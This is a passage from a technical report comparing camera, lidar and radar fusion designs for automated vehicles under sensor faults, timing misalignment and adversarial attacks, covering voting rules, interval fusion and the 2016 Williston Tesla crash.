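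In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) compare early fusion with a later join for choosing which of 64 narrow radio beams should serve a vehicle. The inputs come from a roadside camera, a lidar and the vehicle's GPS position. Their early-fusion network stacks all the inputs as image channels. The network they call "late fusion" joins learned features, which this report calls intermediate fusion.

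With every sensor working and no special training, the two designs were nearly equal, choosing the best beam in 49% and 48% of cases. Both did much worse when the camera failed, and training with sensor dropout recovered much of the lost accuracy in both. The comparison can't show which design is more robust, because the two networks were trained differently. The intermediate network had a separate loss function for each sensor, and its dropout sometimes removed two sensors at once, while the early network's dropout never removed more than one.

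Hosseini and colleagues tested partial damage, such as blur, fog and frozen GPS positions, only on the intermediate network. Training with a mixture of faults improved its accuracy under every fault. The largest gain was 32 percentage points, when the lidar was missing and the camera image was blurred. The training also helped with much stronger blur than the training data contained. In a run of 100 consecutive samples with working sensors, the longest stretch in which the correct beam was among the network's top three predictions rose from 16 samples to 32.

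### Partial damage and bad weather

A sensor that still supplies some data is often far more useful than one that supplies none. Kumar and colleagues randomly removed lidar points from the input to a trained BEVFusion model, without retraining it. The score fell from 68.5 to 67.3 with 30% of the points removed, to 64.0 with 60% and to 50.1 with 90%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, removing all the points brought the score to zero. BEVFusion normally merges ten successive lidar sweeps, so the remaining 10% may be about as many points as in a single sweep. Random removal also leaves a few points on most nearby objects, so the grid still looks roughly as it did in training.

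The pattern of the loss therefore matters as well as the amount. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the lidar to a 120-degree view, a third of the full circle, BEVFusion scored 20.2, which is 30% of its normal score. That is about what one would expect if the network detected almost nothing in the directions where only the cameras worked. Grace-BEV scored 41.1, although its router still applies a single value of α to the whole scene, regardless of which directions the lidar covers.

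Kumar and colleagues also blurred parts of the camera images to imitate dirt or fog on the lens. BEVFusion scored 65.7, slightly more than with lidar alone, so the damaged images still helped a little, whereas the blank images in Zhang and colleagues' test hurt performance.

Most of these tests simulate the damage, and the simulations vary. Zhang and colleagues and Narayanan and colleagues both report results for nuScenes-C, a benchmark that adds artificial weather and sensor noise to nuScenes. Narayanan and colleagues list a score of 62.8 for BEVFusion in snow, while Zhang and colleagues' scores at five levels of snow average 28.8. The results for a camera-only detector are close, at 5.1 in Narayanan and colleagues and an average of 4.5 in Zhang and colleagues, but those for a lidar-only detector are 55.9 and an average of 27.9. The difference must come mainly from how each simulates snow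 for the lidar. Zhang and colleagues' version adds false points, and at the heaviest level every detector scores below 3.

Heavy snow also limits how much a fallback can help. At the second-heaviest level, the camera-only detector scored 0.0 and the lidar-only detector 11.9. BEVFusion scored 7.0, so combining the sensors was worse than using the lidar alone. Grace-BEV scored 12.1, hardly more than the lidar-only detector, because neither sensor was still providing much useful data.

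### When a blinded sensor votes

In late fusion, a failed lidar can't affect the camera detector, which never receives lidar data. But the lidar detector still sends its output to the combining rule. If the lidar produces an empty point cloud, its detector returns an empty list of objects, as it would on an empty road, and the rule may treat that list as evidence that no one is there.

The weighted rule of Chair and Varshney shows how large the error is when a dead lidar's silence is counted as a non-detection. In the earlier example, the initial probability of a pedestrian was 10%, a detection by the camera multiplied the odds by 12, and a non-detection by the lidar divided them by 9. If only the camera detects the pedestrian, the rule gives a probability of 13%. But a dead lidar detects nothing whether or not a pedestrian is there, so its output should leave the odds unchanged. The correct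 odds are 1/9 × 12 = 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

The fusion rule can handle a failed sensor if it uses that sensor's current error rates. A "no" from a sensor with miss rate M and ghost rate F multiplies the odds that an object is present by M/(1 − F). A blind sensor has M = 1 and F = 0, so the factor is 1 and its "no" leaves the odds unchanged. The rule gives the wrong odds when it still uses error rates measured while the sensor was healthy.

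Often the car will only suspect a fault. Let h be the probability that the lidar is working, and assume that a dead lidar always reports nothing and that faults are no more likely when a pedestrian is present. A "no" then multiplies the odds by

(hM + 1 − h) / (1 − hF).

With M and F both at 10% and h at 50%, the factor is 0.58, and the probability of a pedestrian is 44%. The car can give the camera more influence even when it isn't certain that the lidar has failed.

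A failed sensor affects a majority vote even more. If three independent channels each miss a danger with probability 10⁻⁵, the vote misses it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If one channel is blind and always reports "safe", both of the others must detect the danger, so the probability of a miss rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is roughly 67,000 times higher than before, and twice that of a single healthy channel. If the system excludes the blind channel and brakes when either of the others reports a danger, the probability of a miss falls to 10⁻¹⁰, but ghost detections become much more common.

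Some late-fusion rules would fail completely. The system Ma and colleagues built for rare objects deletes any camera box without a matching lidar box. If its lidar stopped working, it would delete every camera detection and report an empty road, the same result as BEVFusion's 0.0. The Chattanooga system keeps unmatched detections, so its camera would still report pedestrians. These conclusions are inferred from the published rules, and none of the experiments described here tests late fusion with a blinded sensor.

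One solution is for each detector to report one of three states for every location: occupied, empty or not observed. A lidar can often distinguish empty from not observed. If its pulses pass through the place where a pedestrian might be standing and return from the wall behind, the place is empty. If no pulses return from that direction, or a parked van blocks the view, the detector should report "not observed", and the combining rule should leave that detector out of the vote for that location.

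### Monitoring the health of a sensor

A health monitor checks whether a sensor is working well enough to use. The simplest monitors check that data arrive on time and that the device passes its own electrical tests. These checks can detect a cut cable but not mud on the lens. Other monitors examine the data for signs of damage, such as a blurred image or a sudden drop in the number of lidar points.

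Zhang and colleagues tested three measures of this kind: the number of lidar points, their density and the share of directions that return any points. They used each measure in place of the learned router to set α in the trained Grace-BEV network. Across five kinds of failure, the simple measures averaged about 45 mAP, the learned router 48.9 and a fixed α of 0.5 35.5. The simple measures therefore gave most of the router's improvement over a fixed α, even though the rest of the network had been trained with the router.

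However, a low count of returns may mean either that dirt covers the lidar or that the car is on an open road with little nearby to reflect the pulses. A strict threshold causes false alarms, and a false alarm makes perception worse if the car responds by switching off a healthy lidar and driving on cameras that score half as well. Waiting for more evidence delays the response, and at 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about seven metres in half a second, almost a quarter of the distance to the pedestrian at the crossing.

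A learned fusion weight doesn't necessarily measure whether a sensor is working. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the lidar data, the average weight, α, fell only from 0.81 to 0.49, so about half the camera features still came from the path that depends on lidar. The router learns whatever value improves detection in combination with the rest of the network, so α is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the lidar is working.

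In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate reliability directly. They damage simulated camera and lidar data in 13 ways and record how badly each part is damaged. The network learns to predict this damage for each location, then reduces the influence of the affected areas before it plans a path. If mud covers one corner of the image, the car can keep using the rest.

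The tests used the CARLA driving simulator, whose driving score multiplies the share of a route that the car completes by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. With a damaged camera and a healthy lidar, the system scored 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser, a standard network that combines features by attention. A network that gave both sensors equal weight scored 14.7, and one with only the damaged camera scored 18.4. Results varied by about six points between runs, so the last two scores are hard to tell apart, but adding a healthy lidar with a fixed weight clearly didn't solve the problem.

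The reliability estimates responded strongly to most kinds of damage. The estimated uncertainty rose to 58 times its normal level when the lidar signal was lost and to 37 times when the camera signal was lost. A shift in the camera's colours raised it by only about 10%. The shift was mild, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether it affected the driving. The result still shows that a monitor that uses the same features as the driving network can't detect a change that those features don't register.

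Total signal loss caused a different problem, because the network could no longer identify which areas were usable. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a health signal from outside the network or a separate fallback policy. Real faults may also look different from simulated ones. A monitor must work on the road to help a driver, which is an issue in the US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings.

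### Timing and alignment faults

Two sensors can both be healthy and still give a wrong result when combined. If the lidar's clock is off by a tenth of a second, the lidar still returns the usual number of points, the camera images are still sharp, and each detector finds a pedestrian on its own. The error appears only when the system combines the two detected positions, so a monitor that checks one sensor at a time won't detect it.

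Software normally uses timestamps to correct for the car's movement between two readings, so a wrong timestamp shifts the measured position of everything the sensor detects. Even with correct timestamps, a cyclist crossing at five metres per second moves half a metre between readings a tenth of a second apart, and the software can correct for this only if it already has an estimate of the cyclist's speed.

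A sensor goes out of alignment when heat, vibration or stress on its mounting turns it slightly. Narayanan and colleagues cite drifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles on the road. The resulting shift in an object's apparent position grows in proportion to its distance from the sensor.

Essl and colleagues tested both kinds of fault with MultiCorrupt, another damaged version of nuScenes. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The table shows it on a scale from 0 to 100.

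| Fault | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Timing, mild | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Timing, severe | 46.8 | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| Alignment, mild | 58.4 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Alignment, severe | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.9 |

SB-BEVFusion and UniBEV handle a missing sensor much better than BEVFusion, but they have almost no advantage when the sensors are out of sync. A network trained with missing data learns to work without a sensor, but not to detect when two plausible sets of features come from different moments.

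SB-BEVFusion scored 69.6 with the lidar alone, but 47.1 when it used both sensors with a severe timing fault. A car that detected the fault could therefore do much better by ignoring the camera, unless the lidar was the delayed sensor, in which case the positions it reported would be out of date.

Another approach is to correct the misalignment. MambaFusion includes a module that compares the camera and lidar features and estimates how far to shift each set. When Narayanan and colleagues turned the cameras by one degree and moved them by 10 centimetres, the detection score fell by 3.2 points with the module and by 5.3 without it. Zhang and colleagues found that Grace-BEV also outperformed BEVFusion with rotations of up to five degrees and delays of up to three frames.

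In late fusion, an offset between sensors causes visible errors once it exceeds the tolerance for matching boxes. A system that keeps unmatched boxes then reports one pedestrian as two people side by side, while a stricter rule may delete one of the boxes or lower its score. But the separate object lists make the fault easier to detect. If the camera and lidar boxes for many objects are all offset in the same direction, a shared timing or alignment fault is much more likely than a separate error for each object. An offset that grows with distance points to a rotated sensor, and one that grows with an object's speed relative to the car points to a clock error.

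## What happens when an attacker controls one sensor

An attacker can choose the changes to sensor data that do the most harm, whereas a fault changes the data without regard to the consequences. Suppose a detector scores a pedestrian by adding up a million pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Random noise of one brightness step per pixel mostly cancels out and shifts the total by about 1,000. An attacker who knows the weights can shift the total by a million by changing every pixel one step in the harmful direction.

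Average failure rates therefore don't apply under attack. A camera channel that misses a hazard once in 100,000 hours of ordinary driving may miss one every time someone attacks it. The dependence factor c has the same limit, because an attack on two sensors is a deliberate common cause of failure.

An attacker who controls one sensor may be able to fool the whole system, because the combining step cannot always tell which sensor is wrong. Engineers often recommend fusion as a defence on the intuition that an attacker would have to fool every sensor.

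### Early and intermediate fusion under the same attacks

In the most direct comparison, from 2020, Wang and colleagues trained four versions of YOLOv4 on Waymo's public driving recordings to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. On 202 unaltered test scenes, their five-channel early-fusion network scored 36.1 mAP and the network that joins features scored 35.0. The camera-only network scored 32.2 and the lidar-only network 23.8.

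The attacks made small, carefully chosen changes to either the image or the positions of the lidar points. Some could alter the whole input, while others could alter only the parts inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do physically. The fusion networks were usually more robust than the single-sensor ones. Early fusion was much more robust than joined features when the attack covered the whole image, but the two were nearly equal under the other attacks.

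Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, the standard defence. At each step, the software computes a harmful change to a training example, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered version. Training with attacks on the whole image reduced the early-fusion network's score on clean data from 36.1 to 20.0. It also made the network less robust to camera attacks, except very strong ones, which every version handled badly. On KITTI, another public set of driving recordings, the clean score fell less, from 47.8 to 41.1.

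Training against camera attacks also made the networks more vulnerable to lidar attacks, plausibly because a network that relies less on the camera relies more on the lidar. Training against attacks on both sensors at once helped only slightly. Attacks confined to the car boxes generally worked better in training than attacks on the whole input. After adversarial training, the difference between early fusion and joined features mostly disappeared.

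How a network represents lidar data may matter as much as where it combines the streams. AVOD, an older detector that places lidar points on a bird's-eye-view grid, was much more vulnerable to lidar attacks than the YOLOv4 networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grid preserves every shifted point, while a filled-in depth image smooths out some of the changes.

Neither fusion network combines decisions, so the experiment says little about voting between separate detectors.

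### One attacked input out of three

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested a design closer to late fusion. Their detectors received a colour image, a lidar depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. One design joined the features from these inputs, while another used a separately trained network for each input and averaged the outputs just before the step that turns them into boxes. The attacker knew the whole system but could alter only one input, changing each value by at most 16 steps on a 256-level scale. The table gives average precision for pedestrians on KITTI.

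| Design | No attack | Colour image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Separate networks, outputs averaged | 77.7 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| Learned gate, trained on attacks | 74.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 79.9 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Network trained without the attacked input | – | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

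Both undefended designs failed even though two of their inputs were clean. Averaging unlimited scores has the same weakness as the product rule, because one extreme value can outweigh the rest. Suppose two clean detectors each give log-odds of +3 (a probability of 95%) and the attacker drives the third to −20. Averaging the log-odds gives −4.7, or a probability of about 1%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 64%, and the median stays at 95%. The failures are therefore strong evidence against averaging unlimited scores, but not against voting.

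The odd-one-out defence adds a small network that compares the three sets of features and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The system combines the features in four ways, one using all three sets and the others each leaving out a different one, and blends the results according to these estimates. Yang and colleagues trained the comparison and fusion parts on attacks against the complete system and left the encoders unchanged, so only about 3% of the parameters needed this training.

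The added network identified the attacked input in 93% to 98% of cases when it compared the separate networks' features, and in 87% to 94% when it compared their boxes and confidence scores instead. Late fusion would therefore keep most, but not all, of the information needed to find an attacked sensor.

The method needs three inputs, because a disagreement between two doesn't reveal which is wrong. It also works less well when the inputs have less in common. On kitchen videos with images, motion and sound, it identified the attacked input in only 73% to 89% of cases. The KITTI test may overstate how well the method works, because the colour image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras. Someone who alters what the cameras record could corrupt two of the three inputs and leave the lidar as the one that disagrees with the others.

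### Attacks that agree with the other sensor

A defence that looks for disagreement can fail if the false data agree with the other sensors. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated false lidar data that ignored the camera image. Fusion was a good defence against this attack, which succeeded less than 1% of the time against some systems. When the false data were consistent with the image, all eight systems in the study were vulnerable, including three that used lidar alone and five that combined it with a camera.

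One of the five was Baidu's Apollo driving software, which uses late fusion. It runs separate detectors for the sensors and merges their results during tracking, when it links detections over time. Keeping the detectors separate wasn't enough to protect it. The camera can confirm that an object is there but can't reliably contradict a false distance.

Attacks on the camera alone can also defeat fusion. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar fusion models and one camera-only model, and all seven failed. The average detection score of a targeted object fell from 0.73 to 0.16. The study focused on models that combine data or features, so it didn't test a vote between detectors.

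An attack on the surroundings reduced overall mAP from 82.4 to 35.3 for two of the fusion models. Both BEVFusion designs lost only about 11 points when their cameras failed completely. The test conditions differ, but the gap suggests that a manipulated camera can do more harm than a failed one.

Stricter consistency checks can discard correct detections. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that use mirrors against lidar, warns that a camera may miss a real obstacle in low light, and that a simple check would then reject the correct lidar detection as false. At the crossing at dusk, such a check could delete the pedestrian in the dark coat even without an attack.

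### Newer tests

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against automated vehicles' perception. Most covered attacks on one type of sensor in isolation, and only a few examined fusion. The review also found a lack of defences that check whether sensors are consistent with one another.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated a coordinated attack that put matching false evidence into camera and lidar data. The attack deceived an early-fusion model in 85.5% of cases across 400 KITTI scenes. This shows that a model trained to look for agreement between sensors can treat coordinated false evidence as confirmation. Because Khan altered recorded data, the figure doesn't show how often an attack on real sensors would succeed.

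Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, extended the tests to five camera-radar models. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images but didn't optimize the changes against any model, so the tests resemble severe faults more than deliberate attacks. Under the strongest blur, the detector CRN fell from 47.3 to about 35 mAP, and RADIANT from 36.3 to about 27. One depth-estimation model's average error grew fivefold.

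The two detectors' scores levelled off near those values under several kinds of blur, probably because the front view had become almost useless while the other cameras remained clean. If so, the intact radar did little to replace the front camera.

Attacks on the radar had much smaller effects. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered either detector's mAP by less than two points. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This discards many false radar points, but a pedestrian missing from the image may never become a candidate. A model can be robust to attacks on a sensor because it hardly uses that sensor.

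The weakness has persisted in newer detectors. *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026) cites evidence that changes to one sensor's data can spread through a fusion model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists fragile multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems. None of these newer works compares early, intermediate and late fusion under the same attack.

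### A guarantee from overlapping intervals

When sensors measure the same quantity, late fusion can offer a guarantee that holds whatever an attacked sensor reports. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. Suppose at most f of the n sensors are wrong. Marzullo's rule finds the points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the range from the lowest to the highest.

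At least n − f sensors are correct, and their intervals all contain the true value. The result must therefore contain it too, whatever the other sensors report.

Suppose a pedestrian is 42 metres away and an attacker controls the lidar:

- The camera reports 38–46 metres.
- The radar reports 41–43 metres.
- The lidar reports 60–61 metres.

With n = 3 and f = 1, the rule keeps points covered by at least two intervals, so the result is 41–43 metres. Averaging the three midpoints would give 48.2 metres. Weighting each midpoint by the inverse square of its interval's width would give 56.6 metres, because the false lidar reading has the narrowest interval. Marzullo also uses the result to identify faults. The lidar's interval doesn't overlap this range, so the lidar must be wrong.

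A more careful attacker can avoid detection. If the lidar reports 38–39 metres, that interval overlaps the camera's, and the result widens to 38–43 metres. The lidar's interval overlaps the result, so the rule doesn't flag it. The true distance is still within the result, but a car that acts on the nearest possible distance will brake earlier than it needs to.

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee study this kind of attacker in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*. If the sensors share a communication line, an attacker who controls the last sensor to transmit can use the other readings to choose the most damaging interval to report. They therefore recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first. Engineers should protect those sensors first, because in the worst case an attacker gains nothing by controlling the least precise ones. If there are known limits on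 how fast the value can change, combining new intervals with earlier ones never widens the fused interval and often narrows it.

The possible width of the result depends on how many sensors are wrong:

| Sensors that may be wrong | Limit on the width of the result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | No wider than some correct sensor's interval |
| At least a third but fewer than half | No wider than some sensor's interval, which may be a false one |
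| Half or more | No limit |

A system with one of its three sensors under attack falls in the middle row. It needs four sensors to reach the top row with one under attack.

The guarantee fails if more than f sensors are wrong. If the attacker also makes the camera report 60–61 metres, that becomes the result, and the rule flags the radar, the only correct sensor. An ordinary error can also make the guarantee fail. If the pedestrian is really at 44 metres, the original radar interval of 41–43 metres is wrong as well as the false lidar reading, and the result of 41–43 metres excludes the true distance.

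This is a serious limitation for learned detectors. Ivanov and colleagues derive the intervals from manufacturers' specifications and known timing errors, but a network that estimates distance from an image has no comparable limit on its error. Wider intervals are safer but less useful. The rule also needs at least three sensors, because with only the radar and the attacked lidar it would return 41–61 metres.

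The intervals must also describe the same object, and a detector that misses the pedestrian supplies no interval. Whether a pedestrian is present is a yes-or-no question, and the equivalent rule for it is a majority vote. An attacker who controls one of three channels and always reports "safe" harms the vote as much as a blind channel would. But the attacker can also report "danger", which raises the ghost rate to about twice that of a single uncompromised channel, and can choose the more harmful error each time.

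*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a way to expose attackers who keep their false readings within plausible limits. The system makes small, deliberate changes to a vehicle's control commands. It then uses sensors known to be secure to calculate which readings are possible without an attack, and compares them with the readings expected under each possible attack. If the two sets don't overlap, detection is guaranteed. The method was tested on a simulated drone with false satellite-positioning and lidar data. It requires some sensors that the attacker can't reach.

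### Certified defences for joint models

Jointly trained models can also have mathematical guarantees, but against a different kind of attacker. The guarantee for Marzullo's rule holds if the attacker controls only a limited number of sensors, whatever those sensors report. Certified defences for joint models usually cover an attacker who can alter every input, but only a limited part of each.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was the first such defence for multimodal models. It runs a model many times, each time on a small random selection of elements from each input, and takes the most common answer. If the attacker has altered only a few elements, many selections contain none of them, and the attack can't change the answers from those runs.

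One test of *MMCert* used video clips of actors expressing emotions. Each run used 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of the possible selections contain no altered frames. The attack can move at most 39% of the answers from the most common answer to a rival, so the most common answer is safe if it leads by more than 78 percentage points. With this amount of tampering, *MMCert* guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips, while an older defence for single inputs, adapted to two, guaranteed a correct answer for none.

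When the attacker could alter ten frames of each kind, the guarantee covered no clips. More runs would give more precise estimates of the lead, but with these settings the formula can't cover more than 11 altered frames of each kind. If an attacker controls the whole video stream, every selection contains altered frames and the guarantee no longer holds.

Random selection can also remove evidence that exists only in the combination of inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested random selection on examples from Hateful Memes that need both picture and caption. It could lose its guarantee even when it kept much of both inputs, because it sometimes removed the word or part of the picture that mattered. The paper's own method adds random noise instead, which preserves more of the connection between picture and caption, and could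 still certify some of the examples for limited changes to both.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies the performance of camera-lidar detectors under physical changes to a scene, such as rotating an object. It reports that fusion improved certified robustness to rotation by 53% compared with single-sensor models. This kind of guarantee covers a specified range of real changes that affect the sensors consistently, so it does not apply when an attacker feeds arbitrary false data through one sensor.

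## How each design settles disagreement between sensors

Sensors often disagree even when they all work and nobody is attacking them. In the nuScenes test by Cao and colleagues, 13.7% of the labelled pedestrians were found only by the camera detector and 20.8% only by the lidar detector, so the two disagreed about one pedestrian in three. These figures leave out cases where one detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

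Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian at the crossing and the lidar detects nothing in the same place. The lidar may have missed a real person because too few points landed on the coat, or because a parked van blocked its view. The camera may have mistaken a poster for a person. Or both sensors may have detected the same person but placed them a few metres apart, so the software failed to match the two detections.

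An early-fusion network takes in the pixels and lidar points together and returns one score. It never produces separate camera and lidar answers, so it has no disagreement to record. Intermediate fusion resolves disagreement in the layers after the join. In the example unit from the discussion of failed sensors, camera evidence alone gives an output of zero, as does an empty patch of road, so the later layers can't distinguish the two. Engineers could save the features from before the join, but would then have to interpret them. However, a joint network can use details that separate detectors discard, such as whether the few lidar points lie on a flat panel.

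When one sensor detects a pedestrian and another doesn't, a late-fusion system has two different lists of objects, and its developers must write or train a rule to resolve the disagreement.

### Any sensor, all sensors or a majority

The simplest rules count how many sensors signal the car to brake. The table assumes three sensors that err independently, each with a 1% miss rate and a 1% ghost rate.

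| The car brakes if | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, working alone, asks | 1% | 1% |
| Any of three asks | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| At least two of three ask | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three ask | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Braking when any of the three sensors detects an obstacle almost eliminates misses but roughly triples ghosts. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports the same factor of three from a talk by Mobileye's chief executive. Three is an upper limit, because two sensors that report a ghost at the same moment cause only one needless stop. Requiring all three sensors to agree almost eliminates ghosts but roughly triples misses. The majority rule falls between these two rules on each kind of error. It also produces fewer misses and fewer ghosts than a single sensor, which no rule for two yes-or-no sensors with these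 error rates can do.

In the dusk example, the radar's vote therefore decides the outcome. The car brakes if the radar also detects someone; otherwise, the majority vote rejects the camera's detection.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away. They call the majority rule "often a suitable compromise" and illustrate it with 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the first sensor never fails, the second fails once and the third fails twice. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' miss rates at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that the vote misses a pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The calculation uses only each sensor's total failures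 and ignores whether any happened in the same encounter. If the second sensor's failure had coincided with one of the third's, the vote would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the estimated rate. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first illustration, and their full framework includes an analysis of dependent failures.

Sensors often disagree only briefly, because they detect the same person at different distances. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian at 30 metres, the radar at 24 and the lidar at 18. The any-sensor rule brakes at 30 metres, the majority rule at 24 and the unanimous rule at 18. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that takes half a second to respond and then slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 19 metres to stop. It would hit the pedestrian at about 14 kilometres per hour under the unanimous rule, but stop in time under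 either of the others. Werling and colleagues therefore describe each channel by its detection distance. A pass-or-fail measure would count a slightly late detection as a total failure, even if the car had lost most of its speed before impact.

The vehicle can also adjust its response to the probability of a pedestrian. Under Chair and Varshney's weighted rule, that probability was 13% when only the camera detected one. This may not justify an emergency stop, but it is a good reason to slow down and collect more readings.

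### An agreement rule at Williston

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer at 74 miles per hour as the truck turned left across the road. The car passed under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, and the automatic emergency brakes did not activate.

Two US agencies investigated the crash: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car would brake automatically only if its camera and radar agreed. The crash therefore looks like a clear example of a miss caused by an agreement rule, with one sensor detecting the trailer and the other preventing the car from braking.

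The recorded data can't show whether one sensor would have produced a braking request on its own. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the system had detected the truck or any other object before the impact. The images recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

NHTSA gives reasons to think that neither sensor would have treated the trailer as a target. The camera system used a Mobileye chip that classified targets from a large collection of images of the rear ends of vehicles, so it would not have counted the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar system was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. If so, a rule that acts on any one sensor's detection would have failed as well. The two sensors work on different physical principles, but their designers had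 built both to prevent rear-end collisions, and this shared limit was a common cause of failure.

The limit was normal at the time. None of the dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. An earlier industry project had excluded such crashes partly because braking for them risked more false activations. NHTSA found no defect. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and cited Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

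Four months after the crash, Tesla moved away from requiring strict agreement between sensors. Its *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that the radar would be able to trigger braking even if the camera detected nothing. Fortune (2016) reported that this could help prevent similar crashes, but that radar is worse than a camera at detecting people.

Most of Tesla's announcement is about the false obstacles that this change would create. The concave bottom of a drink can reflects radar so strongly that it can look like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign beyond a rise can seem to stand in the road. The software would compare radar snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to remove false reflections. Tesla's cars would also record the locations of stationary radar objects that drivers passed safely, and add those objects to a list to ignore. Braking would begin gently and reach full force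 only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision. However, the system could mistake a truck stopped under a listed sign for the sign.

### Matching objects before comparing them

A rule can compare two reports about a pedestrian only after the software has decided that they concern the same pedestrian. This step, called association or matching, usually pairs detections that lie close together and leaves the rest unpaired.

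When a system matches detections from two sensors, it has to judge the gap between them against each sensor's typical errors. At 30 metres, a camera might place a person to within 20 centimetres from side to side but misjudge the distance by 2 metres, while a lidar might be accurate to 10 centimetres both ways. If the two detections are 3 metres apart along the line of sight, the gap is only 1.5 times the combined uncertainty, so they could easily be the same person. A sideways gap of 1 metre is 4.5 times the combined uncertainty, which suggests two different people. A fixed search radius of 2 metres would wrongly reject the first pair and match the second.

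In crowds, the software can also pair detections of different people. Suppose two pedestrians stand a metre apart, and a small rotation of the lidar shifts its detections 60 centimetres to the right. Measured from the left-hand person, the camera places the two at 0 and 1.0 metres, and the lidar places them at 0.6 and 1.6. The closest pair is the camera's detection at 1.0 and the lidar's at 0.6, which belong to different people. If the software accepts that pair first, the remaining detections are 1.6 metres apart, and a 1-metre limit leaves them unpaired. The fusion rule then receives one agreement and two conflicts, although both sensors detected both people. Choosing all the pairs together to minimise their total distance matches the detections correctly here, with a gap of 0.6 metres in each pair.

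A false conflict of this kind can make a good fusion rule give the wrong result. A rule that requires agreement would delete both unmatched detections and lose a pedestrian whom both sensors had found, while a rule that accepts a detection from any sensor would report three people. The reverse error, a false agreement, occurs when the camera detects only the person on the left and the lidar detects only the person on the right. The software may merge the two into one high-confidence detection, leaving the second person off the list.

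False conflicts can also make a car stop when nothing is wrong. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares designs for automated vehicles, discusses one that switches to a fallback when two different perception systems disagree. That design's main drawback is that many insignificant differences between the systems can trigger the switch and stop the vehicle.

BMW's framework avoids matching objects across sensors in its emergency braking example. Each of the three channels tracks objects with its own sensor and requests braking if one is in the car's lane and within the safe following distance. The voter receives only these requests and counts them, without checking whether two channels detected the same object. This makes the voter simple enough that Werling and colleagues assume it works exactly as specified. However, unrelated errors can add up to a majority. If the radar reports a ghost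 on the left of the lane and the camera reports another on the right, the car brakes even though no two sensors reported the same object.

During normal driving, a separate comfort channel controls the car, and the vote takes effect only if that channel doesn't respond strongly enough. In BMW's actual system, the comfort channel uses a fusion of all the sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also combines several methods, including a voter among AI perception models and a simpler fallback path that uses no AI.

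### Combining degrees of belief

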